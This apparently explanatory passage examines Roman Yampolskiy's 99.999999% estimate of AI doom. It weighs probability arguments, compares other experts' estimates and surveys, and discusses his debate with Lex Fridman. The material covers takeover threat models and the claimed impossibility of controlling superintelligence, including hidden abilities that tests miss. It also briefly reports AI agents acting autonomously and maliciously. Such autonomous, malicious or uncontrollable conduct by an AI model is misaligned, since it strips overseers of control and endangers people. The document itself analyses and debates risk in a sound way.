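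Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument lower an extremely high estimate, just as they raise an extremely low one. Suppose, in Yampolskiy's favour, that catastrophe is certain if his argument is sound, and that the risk is 50% if it is flawed. The overall probability is then 100% minus half the chance of a flaw. To reach 99.999999%, the chance of a flaw can be no higher than one in 50 million, while for 99.9% it can be as high as one in 500. Someone more pessimistic might put the risk at 99% even if the argument is flawed, but 99.999999% would still require the chance of a flaw to be no higher than one in a million.

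Arguments fail much more often than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. If the risk is still 50% when the argument fails, those rates would put Yampolskiy's figure between 99.5% and 99.95%. Even this is generous, because his conclusion rests on several arguments, some of them informal. The arguments could also all be correct and still not apply to the systems people build.

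Yampolskiy cannot easily dismiss this kind of doubt, because he has spent his career raising it. He told Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in theorems they had accepted for hundreds of years, and he accepts that his own forecast could be wrong. A person who thinks there is even a 1% chance of a mistake that matters cannot also hold the eight-nines figure, unless doom is almost as certain without the argument.

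His best answer is probably the rule he gave Nielson, of adding a nine for each independent reason to expect doom. The rule has some merit, and Ord and colleagues agree that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything rests on a flaw. If eight independent arguments each had a 90% chance of being enough to establish doom, they would all fail only one time in 100 million, which gives the eight nines in his estimate.

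The arguments he hears are probably not "independent". The people he meets may describe different disasters, but most of them presumably assume that someone will build a superintelligence and that people won't be able to stop it. If a shared assumption has a 1% chance of being false, and the risk would be 50% if it is false, further arguments that rely on it can't raise the total above 99.5%. By the same logic, he would have to take nines away when he met people with independent reasons for optimism, though he told Nielson that he has heard no compelling ones.

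### What Yampolskiy meant by the nines

Yampolskiy's figures are much further apart than they look as percentages. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* and the 99.9% in Business Insider may give readers much the same impression. As odds, 99.9% is 999 to 1 and 99.999999% is 99,999,999 to 1, a difference of about 100,000 times. To move from the lower figure to the higher, a person would need evidence about 100,000 times more likely to turn up if doom is coming than if it isn't. By the same measure, moving from 50% to 99.9% takes evidence only 999 times more likely. Yampolskiy posted the higher figure himself and later did not correct Rogan's 99.9%, and he has never pointed to any evidence that would account for the gap.

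Perhaps no argument supports so many nines, because Yampolskiy never meant them as a measurement. In September 2026, Hagens asked whether he had recently changed his odds of 99% for human extinction, and Yampolskiy said that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared this to the odds of making a perpetual motion machine, which he said would be zero. He added that the nines don't correspond to properties of a model, and called the figure "a general statement".

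This is the clearest explanation he has given, and it makes the gap between 99.9% and 99.999999% unimportant, since both would mean "practically certain". It fits what he told Rogan the year before, but fits less well with his rule about adding nines, which implies that the number of nines matters. If the figure stands for the impossibility of control, it covers only the second of the three steps and leaves out whether anyone builds a superintelligence and what happens afterwards. When Hagens asked about the odds of someone building one, Yampolskiy gave no percentage and said that the labs would "probably" do so the following year.

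### Doubts about all such numbers

Some critics reject modest estimates of AI doom as well as extreme ones. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and aviation has a century of safety data, but there is no record of AI causing extinction. She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics who argued in 2024 that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. In her view, averaging many experts' hunches doesn't help, because the average has no better basis than the hunches themselves.

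Some people who give estimates agree. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has given a figure of 10 to 20%, said that anyone estimating such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he didn't know how to put a probability on building a friendly AI, and that any estimate would be "wildly unstable".

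In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) makes a more practical complaint. He recalls the advice of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to tie a prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't help with a prediction that everyone will die. Tetlock is now involved in a project that asks AI forecasters about smaller disasters too, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, which people could observe and learn from. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether the computers would be mainframes or laptops.

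These are fair criticisms, but people still have to decide whether to build the technology, and doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned of disaster. Risk managers often rely on imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgement because nothing better is available. Giving a rough number at least makes a view clear enough for others to challenge. People could object that Yampolskiy had left no room for an asteroid strike because he gave a specific number instead of saying only that doom was very likely.

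A rough estimate can reasonably distinguish 10% from 90%, but not 99.9% from 99.999999%. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90% in a scenario where someone develops transformative AI very soon. His objection applies to confident optimists as well as Yampolskiy. With the 50% fallback used above, an estimate would exceed 90% only if the chance of a serious flaw in the case for doom were below one in five.

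Yampolskiy could reply that high confidence is appropriate when something is impossible, and that nobody criticizes an engineer for being more than 90% sure that a perpetual motion machine won't work. That would be a good reply if he had a law comparable to the conservation of energy, but his case for caution doesn't depend on one. When Fridman doubted that AGI was close, Yampolskiy granted that Fridman might be completely right, but asked him how probable he thought that was. Even with a 10% chance that Fridman was wrong, Yampolskiy said, "we're betting all of humanity".

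## How the figure compares with other estimates

Few well-known people give a p(doom) above 90%. Even Yudkowsky, probably the most pessimistic after Yampolskiy, is usually listed at "over 95%". The table compares Yampolskiy's highest figure with eleven others. "Not given" means people usually quote the number without that detail.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Horizon | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
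| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | Not given | Not given | April 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic safety researcher | Over 10% | AI killing all humans | 10 years | None | September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI ending humanity | Not given | None | Spring 2024 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not given | None | September 2025 |
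| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% before allowing for others' views | Not given | Not given | Not given | June 2024 |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | Humans dooming themselves, with AI as a cause | Not given | None | October 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future | 10 years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | April 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind | 50% | Not given | Not given | Someone creates superintelligence | October 2026 |
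| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70–80% | Not given | Not given | Not given | April 2025 |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | Over 90% | Not given | Not given | Not given | April 2025 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Undated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% | Not given | Not given | Not given | March 2024 |

### Different questions behind the numbers

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term because it can mean many things. It might be the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, or within two hundred, or shortly after someone builds AGI or superintelligence. Two people may also disagree about the next ten years because only one of them thinks today's language models can lead to AGI, but still agree about what a superintelligence would do.

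A commenter on King's post imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think AI will probably take power from people without killing them. Alice counts that as doom, so she puts the chance of doom at 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he puts it at 5%. Alice wrongly concludes from his number that he expects people to stay in charge.

One person's estimate can also vary with the outcome being estimated. Christiano gave 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about 20% to an AI takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his 46% alongside Yampolskiy's 99.9%, with a warning that definitions of doom vary. More recently, Christiano has described the danger without a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible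 loss of control very soon.

Amodei's estimate also covers outcomes less severe than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier version of it, a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Many people could survive such an outcome. Aaronson's range is wide partly because his answer depends on how doom is defined.

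Hubinger's estimate is unusually specific because it covers a set period, "within the next decade". He posted it after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, it would reach 65% over a century, so Hubinger may be much more pessimistic than Musk, who gave a similar number with no deadline. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's time period correctly but then misstates it as "by 2030".

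Irving's estimate is the only one in the table that is explicitly conditional on someone creating a superintelligence, which Yampolskiy often assumes. Yudkowsky makes the same assumption in the title of the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of the eleven estimates is for the hundred-year period that Fridman proposed to Yampolskiy.

Hinton puts the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the arguments, but lowers it to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Yampolskiy also adjusts for other people's views, but his rule about adding nines only raises his estimate.

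### The distance in odds

Yampolskiy's and Yudkowsky's estimates are within five percentage points of each other, but they differ greatly when expressed as odds. A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, while 99.999999% is almost 100 million to 1, about five million times higher. The gap may be smaller because Yudkowsky's figure is "over" 95%.

The estimates can also be compared by how many powers of ten their odds are from even. A 10% estimate is about one power of ten below even odds, Yudkowsky's 95% is 1.3 above, and Yampolskiy's 99.999999% is eight above. On this scale, Yampolskiy is three times as far from Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky is from 10%.

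LeCun's 0.01% is a 1 in 10,000 chance of doom, while Yampolskiy's highest figure, 99.999999%, leaves a 1 in 100 million chance of avoiding it. On a logarithmic scale of odds, Yampolskiy's figure is about twice as far from even odds as LeCun's. The 99.99% that Axios attributes to Yampolskiy would be exactly as extreme as LeCun's number, and 99.9% would be less extreme.

LeCun may think doom is even less likely than 0.01%. TechRadar explains his number as "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Ord and colleagues cite a chance of about one in a billion a year that a large asteroid hits the Earth, or roughly one in 10 million a century. An estimate that low would make LeCun almost as certain that doom won't happen as Yampolskiy is that it will, and just as exposed to the chance that his argument contains a mistake. By September 2026 he was more cautious. According to Axios, he told people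 that any guess was a wild one and called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### What surveys have found

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One of several versions of their extinction question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A version limited to the next hundred years had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The means are higher because a minority gave very high answers.

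Yampolskiy's estimate is well above the usual range. The middle 90% of answers to the question without a time limit ran from 0% to 70%, though at least one person answered 100%. Another question assumed that AI could outperform humans at every task, which is close to Yampolskiy's condition. Only 38% of respondents to that question gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

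About 20,000 researchers were invited, so only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also declined, the averages are too high. On the other hand, the survey is three years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

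More recent surveys have covered smaller, more worried groups. In February 2026, organizers of a summit for people who work on existential risk asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The highest answer was 95%, so nobody came near Yampolskiy's figure, even in a group chosen for its concern about such risks. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the speakers began, and the average was about 50%. Such audiences are self-selected, so their answers are a poor guide to what experts think.

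Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that the answers are unlikely to be independent, since the models' training data probably include the published polls. The study is better evidence of which numbers are common in writing about AI than of the risk itself.

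If Yampolskiy had a proof that control is impossible, other people's estimates wouldn't matter. Without one, the much lower estimates from most people who know the arguments well and find them frightening count against his 99.999999%.

### A newcomer to the arguments

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how someone new to the subject tries to form a view. He had always worried more about climate change. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. At the time he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

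Gowers now puts his arguments from that conversation in a bottom layer of arguments that come to mind first. The next layer contains the standard replies, the one above it contains the replies to those, and so on. He returned to the question in 2026, after Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research for AI safety and invited Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers hopes that people who dismiss the risk will at least learn the replies to their first objections, but he says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

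Yampolskiy's approach differs because an impossibility proof, if sound, would make the higher layers unnecessary. Without a proof, he has to answer objections one by one, as everyone else does.

### Fridman's case for gradual progress

On his podcast, Lex Fridman argued that AI advances in steps small enough to give people warning. He said that using GPT-4 gives developers some idea of what GPT-5 will be able to do, and that no model will go straight from helping people write emails to destroying civilization. In his view, the first time a system did something alarming but survivable, everyone would take the danger seriously, governments would regulate and engineers would build defences.

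Yampolskiy answered that developers learn what a model can do only after training it. He imagined a nine-month training run that starts at about human level and produces a superintelligence after two months, so the system is already dangerous by the time anyone tests it. Testers also find only the abilities they think to look for. A person might be able to multiply 20-digit numbers in their head, he said, but "you have to know to ask". And a system that passes its tests can keep learning after its release, as a child does.

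Fridman doubted that a model's hidden abilities could be vastly greater than its visible ones. He also thought people would take one or two decades to trust an AI with power grids, airlines and the economy. Yampolskiy said he hoped Fridman was right, but expected people to hand over control much faster if the AI got better results.

Fridman and Yampolskiy also disagreed about what people would do with the extra time. Fridman, like LeCun, saw open research on weak systems as a way to learn how things go wrong before the stakes are high. Yampolskiy agreed that open-source software had worked well historically, but he thought each harmless release would encourage developers to release the next model. He said researchers had made almost no progress on the underlying problem, and he saw no reason to expect them to do better when they are closer to the danger.

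Events since then have partly supported each of them. Axios cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, but also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. So people have had warnings before a catastrophe, as Fridman expected, and some have responded. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. But the signatories also support Yampolskiy's case when they say that those tools don't yet exist and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down. They see a real risk that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, in which case the steps would no longer be small.

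### What the difference means for action

Musk accepts a 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity because, he said, "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". Yampolskiy thought the estimate was too low and also objected to the idea that the risk is worth taking. He didn't see why anyone with Musk's worries would pursue the technology, and he said that building it before a competitor wouldn't help, since an uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever builds it.

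Odds give a simple way to test Musk's reasoning. Let p be the probability of extinction, B the benefit of building the technology if all goes well, and L the loss if everyone dies. Building it is worthwhile on average only if

B / L > p / (1 − p).

At a 10% probability of doom, the benefit must be at least a ninth as large as the harm of extinction, and at 20% it must be at least a quarter as large. At 99.999999%, it would have to be about 100 million times as large.

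A 10% risk of extinction is too high for anyone who thinks extinction would be more than nine times as bad as a successful superintelligence would be good. Many people would probably think so, since extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. People may also give up less than it seems by not building superintelligence. Yampolskiy told Fridman that narrow AI systems, like those that predict how proteins fold, could provide most of the benefits without it. And if people only pause, they lose only the benefits of the years they wait.

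Fridman compared the choice to accepting cars, which kill tens of thousands of Americans a year but which most people think are worth having. Yampolskiy replied that such a judgment needs data, and that collecting it here means experimenting on eight billion people who can't give informed consent because nobody understands what they'd be consenting to.

People can support slowing AI development without sharing Yampolskiy's near-certainty. *Cutting AI safety down to size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe as more than enough reason to seek a pause, and argues that differences above that level rarely change what to do. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the most advanced development. In the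 Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

The size of the estimate matters more for what people should do if development continues. If a careful company could cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it might have a good reason to build superintelligence before a careless one did. Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible, in which case the company's care would ultimately not change the outcome.

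The value of safety research depends on the number in the same way. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. But if the overall probability of extinction were 99.999999%, the expected number of survivors would be about 80 out of eight billion people. Safety research and campaigning could not save more than that on average, because the estimate already accounts for their chances of success.

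Yampolskiy sees some use for the research, but he expects defenders to fall behind eventually, so he thinks it can at best delay disaster. He doubts that more money would change this, because ten times the computing power gives a better model but ten times the funding doesn't give ten times the safety. Someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate could hope for more, since research that halved the risk would be an enormous achievement, and a pause would give researchers time to finish it. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them.

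Yampolskiy told Fridman that any safety work seems like a good idea while nobody is slowing down. He also warned that it can backfire, because a system that could turn its own neural network into readable code could improve itself much more easily.
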